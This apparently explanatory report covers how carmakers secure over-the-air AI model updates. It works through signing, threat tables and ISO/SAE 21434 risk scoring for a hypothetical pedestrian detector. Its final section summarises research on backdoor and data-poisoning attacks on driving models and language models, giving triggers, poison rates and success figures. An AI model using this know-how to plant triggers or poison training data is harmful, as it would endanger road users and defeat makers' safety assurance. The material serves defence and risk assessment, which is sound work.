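# Securing AI model updates in connected vehicles

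## How an AI model reaches a car and where it can be tampered with

Connected vehicles are cars, vans and lorries with their own internet link, usually through a built-in mobile connection. Carmakers use this link to send new software to vehicles they have already sold. Some of that software now consists of AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. These models detect pedestrians and lane markings, and in some cars they steer and brake. A carmaker that updates a model wirelessly has to make sure that the model it approved is sound and that every car installs exactly that model.

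A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), computers that each run a system such as the engine, airbags or driver assistance, as Mihalascu explains in *Yes, Your Car Needs Software Updates. Even After You Buy It*. An over-the-air (OTA) update sends new software to these units through the mobile network or Wi-Fi, so the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer. Some cars can update only their navigation and entertainment this way, while others can update a wider range of units.

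With AI models, data also flows from the cars to the maker. Hyundai Motor Group announced in August 2026 that it would collect driving data from its fleet, use it to improve autonomous driving and send the improvements back over the air, as WardsAuto (2026) reported. Collection begins with the Grandeur sedan in South Korea. Hyundai also plans to standardise its sensors around technology from the chip company Nvidia, which makes a supplier part of this process.

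A hypothetical carmaker has 400,000 cars on the road, each with a model that detects pedestrians in camera images and sends its detections to the emergency braking system. The cars run version 8 of the model, which misses some people who step out between parked vehicles at night. The carmaker wants to replace it with version 9.

### From recorded driving to a finished package

Cars first upload short clips of night driving to storage that the carmaker rents from a cloud provider. A labelling contractor then marks every pedestrian in the clips, though a larger model can do this instead. *AdaptAV* (2026), a research system for retraining a vehicle's vision model, uses a highly accurate "oracle" model in the cloud so that retraining needs no human involvement. Any systematic error in the oracle therefore passes into the car's model without human review.

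Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until its outputs match the labels. The carmaker's engineers usually start from existing weights, from their own version 8 or a supplier's general vision model. Outside tools can affect the model at several stages. NVIDIA's *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* advertises software for everything from data preparation and training to deployment.

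The next step is testing, which *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes for self-driving fleets. Operators check the code for simple errors, replay recorded sensor data through the new software to compare its outputs with the old version's, and run simulations with millions of invented scenes. They then run the new software in real vehicles in shadow mode, where it processes live data but controls nothing.

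The chip in a car is much weaker than the computers that trained the model, so engineers convert the weights to a smaller form, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) notes that even then, the car's limited computing power caps how capable the model can be. Conversion also matters for security because it produces a new file with different numbers. Test results for the original weights may not carry over, so the maker has to test the converted file as well.

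Finally, the maker builds the package. Bhattacharjee and Shi advise shipping the weights with the code that prepares the camera image, the code that interprets the output, and the sensor calibrations. A car that received new weights but kept old calibrations would be running an untested combination.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The car now needs a way to recognise the genuine package. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. For example, if a toy file holds a single weight, the character 2, the common hash function SHA-256 turns it into a 64-character string that begins d4735e3a. If the weight is changed to 3, the string begins 4e074085. A real model file has millions of weights, but its hash is still 64 characters long, and changing any one weight changes the hash just as thoroughly.

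A hash alone does not stop an attacker, who could replace the package and publish a matching hash beside it. A digital signature lets the car detect the replacement, using a pair of linked numbers called keys. The carmaker keeps the private key secret, ideally in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that uses keys without revealing them. It builds the public key into every car. To sign version 9, the carmaker's system calculates the package's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which is sent with the package. The car hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. If anyone has altered even one bit or signed with another key, the check fails and the car refuses the package. Someone who extracts the public key from a car can use it only to check signatures, not to make them.

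*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) presents a design for AI models that detect attacks on cars. To update these models, the operator signs the weights, and each vehicle verifies the signature before installing them.

### From the server to the road

The signed package goes to an update server, often at a cloud provider, and the cars download it in the background. Each car waits to install it until it is parked with enough charge. In Bhattacharjee and Shi's procedure, the vehicle first confirms that the package suits its hardware, verifies the signatures and runs quick checks on the model's speed and accuracy. It then writes the new software to a spare section of storage while the old software keeps running, switches over, and switches back if something fails.

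At activation, version 9 starts to inform the brakes. The old and new versions can run at the same time for a while before that. *AdaptAV* found that running two copies of a small detection model at once on an in-vehicle Nvidia computer slowed each copy by less than a millisecond. After activation, the cars report events such as unexpected braking or a computer restarting. A careful maker sends version 9 to a small group of cars before the rest, so the fleet runs a mixture of versions for days or weeks.

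### How a model update differs from ordinary software

The most obvious difference is size. An update package for a self-driving vehicle can take up gigabytes. At one gigabyte per car, the example fleet has to download 400 terabytes, and a lost connection or a flat battery is more likely to interrupt a long download. Makers reduce the load by sending only the differences between the old and new files. This works well when a programmer has edited a few functions, but it saves much less after full retraining, which slightly changes almost every weight.

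A reviewer also cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Comparing two versions of ordinary code may show that somebody deleted a safety check, but comparing versions 8 and 9 of a model shows millions of slightly different numbers. What a network has learned is spread across all its connections, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) explains, so no single place holds the rule for recognising a pedestrian.

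The number of changed weights does not indicate how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) switched individual weights from positive to negative or the reverse. One or two well-chosen switches made object detection collapse in two widely used types of model, yet up to 100,000 random switches did not consistently lower accuracy in many image classifiers. A hash detects both kinds of change, provided the maker calculated it before the change.

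The difference that causes the most trouble in practice is that retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. For example, version 9 might detect more people at night but miss some cyclists at noon that the old version detected. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these failures negative flips and notes that they can include cases the old model got right with high confidence.

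*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retraining on planners, the models that choose a car's path. It retrained two planners on successive batches of real driving logs and compared the old and new versions on 56 short simulated scenarios. The original PlanTF passed 32 scenarios. After all its weights were retrained, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only 4 that it had failed before. The original Diffusion Planner passed 48; after retraining, it failed 14 of those and passed 3 that it had failed before. With a more cautious method, which froze the original weights, trained a small add-on and mixed in earlier examples, Diffusion Planner failed only 1 scenario it had passed before and passed 2 it had failed. Half of the twelve retrained PlanTF models predicted recorded paths better than the original did, but all twelve scored lower when they drove in simulation.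 These are small tests on planners, so they give no failure rate for a pedestrian detector, but they are good reason for a maker to compare version 9 with version 8 case by case and to distrust an improved average.

The damage can also appear in a component that nobody changed. In some driving systems, the vision model passes its internal numbers directly to the part that decides how to drive. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines retraining only the vision model, which shifts those numbers and can make the unchanged driving part perform worse. Adding a small conversion layer between the two kept more than 91% of the original driving score in the hardest test, so engineers can repair the problem if they look for it. The example fleet faces a milder form of this problem. If version 9 reports the same pedestrians as version 8 but with lower confidence scores,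 brakes tuned to the old scores will react later.

### Where an attacker could get in

An annex to UN Regulation No. 155, the vehicle cybersecurity regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists threats and countermeasures. It covers dishonest staff, break-ins at servers, code injected during transmission, stolen signing keys and attacks that block genuine updates. The table below combines those entries with the points specific to AI models, in the order of the stages version 9 passes through on its way to the car.

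| Point in the journey | Who handles it | What an attacker would need | Control that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving data and labels | Carmaker, labelling contractor, cloud provider | Permission to change stored clips or labels, or a way to feed in false ones | Few people with write access; logs; a hash for each dataset |
| Outside models and code libraries | Suppliers | Control over a file that the training system loads | Fixed versions with known hashes; signed models; tests on arrival |
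| Training | Carmaker, cloud provider | An account that can alter the code, settings or saved weights | Separate accounts; signed intermediate files; a record of how the model was made |
| Testing | Carmaker | Ability to change the test data or the recorded result | Testers and test data independent of the training team |
| Conversion and packaging | Carmaker, chip supplier | A corrupted conversion tool, or access to the computer that runs it | Tests on the converted file; a hash of the exact file tested |
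| Signing | Carmaker | The private key, or a way to get a bad file approved | HSM; approval by more than one person |
| Storage on the update server | Cloud provider, carmaker | A staff login or a break-in | Signature check in the car; access limits |
| Transmission | Network operator | A position between server and car | Signature check in the car; encryption |
| Choice of version | Update server, vehicle | A genuine but outdated package with a known weakness | Refusal of older versions unless the maker authorises them |
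| Availability of the update | Cloud provider, network operator | Enough traffic to overwhelm the server | Spare capacity and recovery plans; alerts for cars that fall behind |
| Installation and running | Vehicle | Control of the ECU, remotely or through a physical port | Checks each time the ECU starts; protected storage |
| Monitoring | Vehicle, carmaker | Ability to falsify or block the cars' reports | Authenticated reports; comparison with other data sources |

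The signing row in the table separates the attacks that a signature check can catch from those it can't. If an attacker alters the package after signing, on the server or on its way to the car, the check detects the change. If the attacker gets in earlier, the carmaker signs the corrupted model and every car accepts it as genuine. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies abroad, makes the same point about data, explaining that hashes and signatures verify a file against its source but don't reveal changes made before publication. UNECE's list includes software that was manipulated before an intact update process, but the countermeasure it gives is secure update procedures, the same as for an attack on the update process itself. For a model, those procedures leave out most of the protection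 needed.

Attacks before signing are also harder to notice. An attacker might poison the training data, changing it so that the model misbehaves, or plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger, which ordinary test images would not contain. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assessed the threats to a pedestrian-detection system and rated tampering as highly likely at only two points, the source of the raw images and the channel that brings them in. They rated the likelihood as medium at every other point. These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of real attacks, but they suggest that a carmaker that spent its whole security budget on the wireless link would leave the points where tampering is most likely unprotected.

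### Tampered updates and defective ones

A tampered update is one that somebody changed without authority. A defective update comes unaltered from the carmaker's own process but behaves badly, perhaps because the labels were poor or the tests had gaps. New Zealand's NCSC also separates the two, listing low-quality data as a risk but not as an intentional attack. Cryptography helps only against tampering, because a defective version 9 still has a correct hash and a valid signature. Only testing and observation on the road can expose the defect.

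In 2025 Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after finding an unintentional defect in its software. The software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, which led to low-speed collisions. Bhattacharjee and Shi report that the company distributed the fix over the air within weeks.

Tampering and gaps in the training data can cause the same visible fault. If version 9 fails to detect people in yellow raincoats, an attacker may have planted a trigger, or the training set may have included too few raincoats. The maker has to stop the update in either case. A gap in the data then calls for more data and retraining, but an intruder may have reached other models too, and retraining in the same compromised system could reproduce the fault.

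Whatever its cause, a fault in version 9 is present in every car that installs it and can occur in any of them when the conditions that trigger it arise, whereas a worn brake hose fails in one car at a time. If each car in the example fleet passes 50 pedestrians a day, the fleet has 20 million encounters daily, and a fault that shows up once in a million encounters would occur about 20 times a day. A test with 100,000 representative encounters would miss that fault about nine times out of ten.

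## Assessing the risk with the engineering standards

The one-in-a-million fault in that calculation occurs at random, wherever the conditions for it happen to arise. An attacker who had planted the fault would know those conditions and could create them. For example, if the attacker had trained version 9 to overlook people near a certain printed pattern, one poster beside a busy crossing could trigger the fault in every passing car that runs version 9.

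Safety engineering developed to handle faults that arise by chance or by mistake. Parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, and two independent parts rarely fail together. Suppose the example cars also carry a radar that detects pedestrians, and that the radar and the camera model each miss one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person about once in a million encounters. An attacker who controls the camera's misses can pick a spot where the radar also does badly, such as beside a parked van, so engineers can no longer multiply the two rates to estimate how often both systems miss.

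The network that carries messages between a car's ECUs has the same weakness. It very rarely fails by chance, as *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) explains for a headlamp system, but an intruder with access can easily block it. Attackers can also use a safety feature to endanger the people it protects. In an example from University of York guidance, false data triggers the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping can be hazardous.

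### Update integrity as a safety requirement

The example carmaker bases its claim that its cars brake for pedestrians on tests of one particular model file. If someone can make the cars run a different file, those tests no longer apply to the cars on the road. The safety argument therefore assumes that the car runs only the approved model, and the carmaker needs evidence for that assumption, just as it does for the brakes.

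In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argued that a system must be secure to be safe. They examined how security affects an existing safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) gives the example of an airbag, which nobody would call safe if an intruder could easily fire it at any time.

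The safety risk from updates extends well beyond the individual car, because every car would accept a bad model that the maker had signed. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* treats the whole update pipeline as a safety-relevant system. A carmaker that accepts this would block a release over an unexplained change to a training dataset, just as it would over a failed braking test.

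The main objection is that engineers can estimate how often a memory chip will fail by testing thousands of chips, but have no comparable way to estimate how often someone will steal a signing key. Attackers respond to money, politics and newly published tools, so a year without incidents is a poor guide to the next. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* supports joint assessment but concedes this point. It argues that the usual quantitative evaluations stop making sense once attacks are included, and reports no known technique for making a numerical safety argument that covers them.

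Safety engineers already manage some hazards without numerical risk estimates. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Programming mistakes have no wear-out rate, so for design mistakes the standard requires more rigorous development and testing as the possible harm grows. A carmaker can treat update integrity the same way, since its risk is also hard to quantify.

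Security engineers also estimate how much effort an attack would take instead of how often it will happen, so they can set a target. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes a planned specification that includes targeted attack feasibility, meaning how difficult an attack should be once the protections are in place. A carmaker could put such a target in a supplier's contract without predicting how many attacks will occur.

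Teams still have to judge how much effort an attack would take, and an optimistic team can decide that an attack is too hard to worry about. To prevent this, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, propose giving a protection no credit in the rating until the required evidence of its strength exists. They wrote the rule for physical attacks on chips, but it would suit a training pipeline equally well. For example, a plan to restrict who can edit labels would get no credit until somebody had tried to get around the restriction.

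### The risk assessment, step by step

The car industry's main method for assessing this risk is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, which ISO and the engineering society SAE published in 2021. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) observe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard specifies what to assess but leaves much of the how to the company, including what each rating means in practice. The team first defines the item, meaning the system under assessment, with its boundary, functions, components and security assumptions. In the example, the item is pedestrian detection and the emergency braking that depends on it.

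Next the team lists the assets, which are the things worth protecting. An asset can be a component or a piece of data, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). The two assets that matter for this comparison are the signed version 9 package and the labelled dataset behind it. Both need integrity, meaning that nobody changes them without authorization.

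A damage scenario describes the harm that follows if an asset loses that protection. Both assets here have the same damage scenario, in which a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at city speed. The team rates the impact on road users in four categories (safety, finance, operation and privacy) as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and derives the safety rating from ISO 26262. A probable death counts as severe, so both attacks get the top rating.

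That scale has no higher rating for a fault that reaches 400,000 cars. An older method from the European research project EVITA, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs compare with the standard, reserves its highest safety score for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving multiple vehicles. Breier and Hou assess reach separately, by asking whether a successful attack on one unit would also compromise others. A carmaker using the standard's scale should record the size of the exposed fleet beside the risk value, or its assessment will weigh a local fault and a fleet-wide one equally.

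The threat scenario describes how the asset loses its protection, and an attack path lists the steps that lead to that loss. For the package, the threat is that someone replaces the file between signing and installation. The attacker would have to break into the update server and then either obtain a valid signature or defeat the car's signature check. For the dataset, the threat is that someone changes images or labels before training. An employee of the labelling contractor already has the access needed, while an outsider would have to take over an account first. Whoever makes the change, it would also have to survive training and testing.

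The team then rates the feasibility of each path from very low to high. The standard's annex gives three example methods. The simplest uses only the attacker's distance, rating an attack over a network high and one that needs physical contact very low. Both example attacks can come over a network, so both would rate high with or without the signature check. A second method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for rating software flaws, which multiplies together 8.22 and four numbers for access, complexity, privileges and user involvement. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack cannot score above 0.91, while any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. A physical attack through an open service port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as one on a well-protected chip.

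The third method adds up points for the effort an attack requires, so it can account for protections. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the standard's point values, as reproduced by Breier and Hou, to the example. The level chosen in each row is illustrative.

| Factor (range of points) | Altered package, signature check in place | Poisoned dataset, contractor's employee | Poisoned dataset, outsider |
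|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed (0–19) | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise (0–8) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Inside knowledge (0–11) | Confidential: 7 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity for access (0–10) | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment (0–9) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 21 |
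| Feasibility | Very low | High | Low |
| Risk value with severe impact (1–5) | 2 | 5 | 3 |

When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the most feasible one. The poisoned dataset therefore gets 5, the maximum, because of the contractor's employee. The altered package gets 2, and the signature check accounts for most of the difference.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) reached a similar view of the data in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, which combined safety and security analysis for the vision networks of automated cars. They rated an attacker's upload of manipulated training images as highly feasible and high risk, and recommended monitoring the integrity of datasets. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, and no incident data or expert panel supports them. They also listed the update and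 training pipeline as an asset but did not analyse it, concentrating instead on weaknesses in the networks.

### How far to trust the scores

A single judgement can change these results substantially. If preparing a poisoned dataset that passes the maker's tests takes up to six months, the employee's time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total from 11 to 24. Feasibility then drops from high to low, and the risk value drops from 5 to 3.

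Breier and Hou found similar swings when they scored one physical attack on a chip's start-up or update check. The attack received all four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's assumed access and whether someone else was assumed to have already worked out the method. For an attack with major impact, the risk value would then range from 1 to 4. Breier and Hou recommend rating a known attack by the effort needed to copy it, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and methods spread in that time.

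Assumptions about how much inside knowledge an attack requires matter just as much. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), ud din and Ahmed compared two attacks on lane keeping that had almost the same physical effect. The attack that needed confidential design data scored 21 points for difficulty, which gave a risk value of 3 when the impact was severe. The other needed no such data and scored 8, which raised the risk value to 5 for the same impact. A carmaker that assumes outsiders know nothing about its training process could underrate its risk in the same way.

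The risk value also leaves out whether anyone would notice the attack. One formula in the standard's annex is R = 1 + I × F, where a severe impact (I) and a high feasibility (F) each count as 2, giving a risk of 5. To account for detection, ud din and Ahmed propose multiplying I × F by E, the share of the attack that the best detector misses. Suppose the example carmaker tests its data checks on deliberately altered copies of the dataset. The risk falls to 1.4 if the checks miss 10% of the copies, but only to 4.8 if they miss 95%. The formula was tested on detectors inside the car, so applying it to datasets is an extension, but it gives the carmaker a reason to measure how well its checks work before relying on them.

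Despite this uncertainty, the comparison between the two attacks is fairly robust. The altered package's score would have to fall from 40 points to 13 to rate high, which could happen only if the signing key or the car's check were much weaker than the maker believes. The dataset's rating depends on who can edit the dataset, which the maker can find out and change.

The last step is risk treatment, in which the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk. The example carmaker could retain the remaining risk to the package, provided it records the assumptions behind that decision, such as the signing key never leaving its HSM, and keeps checking them. It should reduce the risk to the dataset. If a second person has to approve every change to the labels, the employee's opportunity might go from easy to difficult, which adds 9 points and lowers the risk value to 3. The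 carmaker could also share the cost of an incident with the contractor, but that would not reduce the danger to the pedestrian.

### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings together set an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. The standard would apply if a memory fault corrupted version 9's weights inside a car. It also has requirements for managing changes and configurations, which a maker needs in order to know what each car is running. It does not address nominal performance, so it does not cover a model that runs as built but overlooks a cyclist.

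ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases like that cyclist's, where a hazard occurs without any fault because the specification or the system's performance isn't good enough. It includes activities during operation as well as design and testing. It excludes cybersecurity threats, as does the draft of the second edition. The standard therefore applies if version 9 misses people in yellow raincoats because the training set had too few of them, but an attack that caused the same behaviour would be outside its scope. An engineer who sees the failure in a test cannot yet know which cause is responsible, so the safety and security teams need to investigate it together.

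ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), explicitly covers the trained model. It sets out a safety lifecycle for AI that includes data and changes after release, and it addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. Its scope excludes the development of AI that isn't part of the vehicle, such as a cloud model that labels training clips, although makers may use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference for such AI where no better guidance exists. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that lasts three years and that ISO can extend once.

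ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), applies once there is an update to send. It covers the update infrastructure, the vehicle and its ECUs, and the assembly and deployment of update packages. It does not cover the development of vehicle functions, so it applies to packaging version 9 but not to retraining it. It also does not prescribe specific technologies, so the maker chooses its own signature scheme.

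ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is for automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task while active. It covers level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over, and level 4, where nobody has to be. It deals with design, testing, field monitoring, safety-related cybersecurity monitoring and changes during operation, and it has an annex on AI. The example cars have driver assistance, so it doesn't apply to them. It would become relevant if the maker put the same pedestrian model into a self-driving taxi.

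That leaves poisoning of the training clips, the attack with the highest score in the worked assessment. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, but *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) reports that the second edition will still leave out systems external to the vehicle and refer readers to other standards for them. The cloud storage that holds the training clips is such a system. A carmaker could therefore follow ISO/SAE 21434 for the car and ISO 24089 for the package and still never assess the place where poisoning would happen. It has to decide for itself to extend its assessment that far. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for a single argument covering both safety and security.

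Most of these documents are due to change, though none of the planned revisions is finished:

| Standard | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | ISO opened a 12-week vote on the draft part covering change management on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | ISO began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO marked it for revision in February 2026; it has abandoned two preliminary follow-up projects |
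| ISO 24089 | 2023 | ISO amended it in 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Krzeszewski expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years |

HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) put the likely publication of the new ISO 26262 in late 2027. The engineering firm also noted that the standard was designed for separate systems such as brakes or steering. It is harder to say where one system ends when a central computer runs many of them, and the new edition inherits this problem. For the example carmaker, a larger version 9 could slow down another function on the same chip, so the assessment has to include that function too.

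### When an update reopens the safety work

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) explains that people normally expect a safety case to stay valid until there is a major change to the system or its use, while security arguments need revisiting more often. With regular retraining, the safety case also needs revisiting more often, because each new model replaces a component on which it depends. The manufacturer then has to work out how much of the old evidence still holds.

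UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to run a software update management system (SUMS), an audited set of company processes for updates. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (Talasila, 2026), an SAE technical paper, analyses how an update made under this system affects work under ISO 26262, including how different methods of writing software to an ECU influence the safety lifecycle. It uses an assessment checklist to identify effects on the standard's work products, the documents and results that engineers must produce, and gives guidance on analysing an update's impact.

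For version 9, the hazard analysis might need little change, because a collision with a pedestrian is as severe as before. The test reports for version 8 would no longer be enough, and the team would have to check the braking thresholds against the new model's confidence scores. Engineers can use a checklist to find those documents, but they need the case-by-case comparison with version 8 to learn whether version 9 now misses cyclists at noon.

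A carmaker can also have reason to reopen its security work when the car hasn't changed. Breier and Hou would revisit a decision when someone publishes an attack on a component family that the vehicle uses. By the same reasoning, the carmaker should reassess the data used to train version 8, which is still running in all 400,000 cars, when someone publishes a new poisoning method.

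## Controlling who can change the training data and the training process

Someone could have tampered with version 8's training data even if the model has run for two years without a visible fault. A poisoned model can score as well as a clean one in ordinary tests, so good results are weak evidence that the data was clean. A carmaker gets more protection from controlling who can change the data, the training code and the computers that run it than from these tests. It should also search the finished model for hidden behaviour, although each available method misses some attacks.

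### How poisoned data changes a model

A model learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the labels, so an attacker can poison the data by adding or changing examples. Crude poisoning, such as scrambling thousands of labels, makes the model worse at everything, and the maker's normal tests will find it.

A backdoor is much harder to find, because ordinary tests don't activate it. To plant one, the attacker pairs a particular feature, the trigger, with the wrong answer in some of the training data. The model learns its normal task from the untouched clips and learns from the altered ones to connect the trigger with the wrong answer.

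*ODPure* (2026), a paper on defending object detectors against backdoors, describes three ways a backdoored detector can fail when the trigger appears. It can misclassify an object, miss it, or report a "ghost" object in an empty space. A car in the example fleet that detected a ghost pedestrian on a motorway might brake hard in front of following traffic.

Some attacks, called clean-label attacks, leave every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal them. For example, if the trigger appears only on correctly labeled cars, the model can learn to treat it as a sign of a car. The model may then mistake a pedestrian carrying the trigger for a car.

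### Experiments on driving models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a detector for US road signs. The researchers added training images of stop signs that carried a picture about the size of a sticky note and were labeled as speed-limit signs. They trained three models, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the pictures, and these models misread 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked images, the models averaged 87.1% to 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. When the researchers stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They give the share of poisoned images only for a simpler test on handwritten digits, where 10% was enough for the backdoor to work.

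That attack assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training run, such as a dishonest contractor. Later researchers tried to attack detectors under more realistic conditions, with mixed results. *BadDet+* (2026) argues that earlier backdoors in object detection had limited practical effectiveness, and criticises tests that always put the trigger in the same place on the object. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was an everyday scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack reached full strength once about 0.9% of the training data contained the trigger, and normal detection stayed stable.

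Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 attacked different kinds of driving model:

- Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, chose a detector that works with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. They added a ball of extra points to a car in 16 of 3,260 training frames and left every label correct. They then tested the model on pedestrians and cyclists with the same ball added.
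- Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a world model, which predicts the next moments of video so that a planner can choose a path. In the altered clips, a delivery rider in yellow appeared in the first four frames and was missing from the next four. The world model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow down two models that answer questions about a driving scene. They added faint reflections to some training images and a long, irrelevant opening to the matching answers.

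| Experiment | Data altered | Attack success | Performance without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons and Li | 0.5% of frames | 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists reported as cars | Detection score of 57.5, against 63.6 before the poisoned training |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% of clips | World model erased the rider and planner drove on in 86.2% of cases, against 12.5% with a clean world model | Path error of 33.8, against 37.2 with a clean world model (lower is better) |
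| Liu and colleagues | 10% of images | Long answer in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, reflection and text | Reported as normal |

The success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. In the lidar attack, the ball of points disrupted detection of nearly all pedestrians and cyclists. The detector reported some as cars and missed most of the others. But Parsons and Li also trained a control model with a ball of random points, and that disrupted detection of every pedestrian too. Their careful design of the ball mainly made the detector more likely to report people as cars, which happened to 63% of pedestrians, compared with 29% for the random ball. Both models scored lower on clean data, but the control's score fell more, so Parsons and Li attribute most of the drop to the extra round of training. They inserted the points into data files and never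 built a physical object.

The main lesson of *BadDreamer* for carmakers is that guarding driving-path labels would not stop an attacker who poisons the training video. The planner trained only on clean paths, but it still planned to drive on because the world model predicted a clear road. A rider in blue caused the same failure in 24.6% of cases, so the trigger was less precise than an attacker would want, and a test set with many kinds of rider might expose the problem by luck. The researchers tested a single driving system and scored its planned paths without letting it drive.

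Attackers also have to trade strength against stealth. In one setting, Liu and colleagues raised their attack's success rate from 2.87% to 70.92% by poisoning 20% of the data instead of 5%. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisoned between 10% and 40% of the recordings used to train end-to-end driving agents, which go directly from observations to driving actions. Poisoning a larger share strengthened the attack but worsened normal driving, which makes tampering easier to notice. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) also poisoned 10% of the data in its experiments. An outsider would struggle to alter that much of a carmaker's data, but an insider with access to the storage might manage it.

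Adding a second sensor does not guarantee safety. *MOBA* (2025) describes a lidar backdoor that uses a physical object mounted on a vehicle, and extends it to models that combine lidar and camera data. The combined model learned the wrong association even though its camera images were clean.

These researchers' results show what altered data can do once it is in the training set, which is a reason to control access. None of the researchers broke into a carmaker's training pipeline, and their results don't indicate how often anyone manages to alter a carmaker's training data.

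### How few examples an attacker needs

The 16 altered lidar frames were a small share of the data. A larger dataset makes a carmaker safer if the attack's success depends on that share. If it depends on the number of altered frames, a larger dataset gives no protection and makes those frames harder to find.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models need more poisoned documents for an attack to work. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models generally trained on more text. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 such documents, although the largest models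 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents it did not work. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team saw the same pattern when it trained finished models further. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of a fixed number of poisoned ones. Continued training on clean text did weaken one of the backdoors, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

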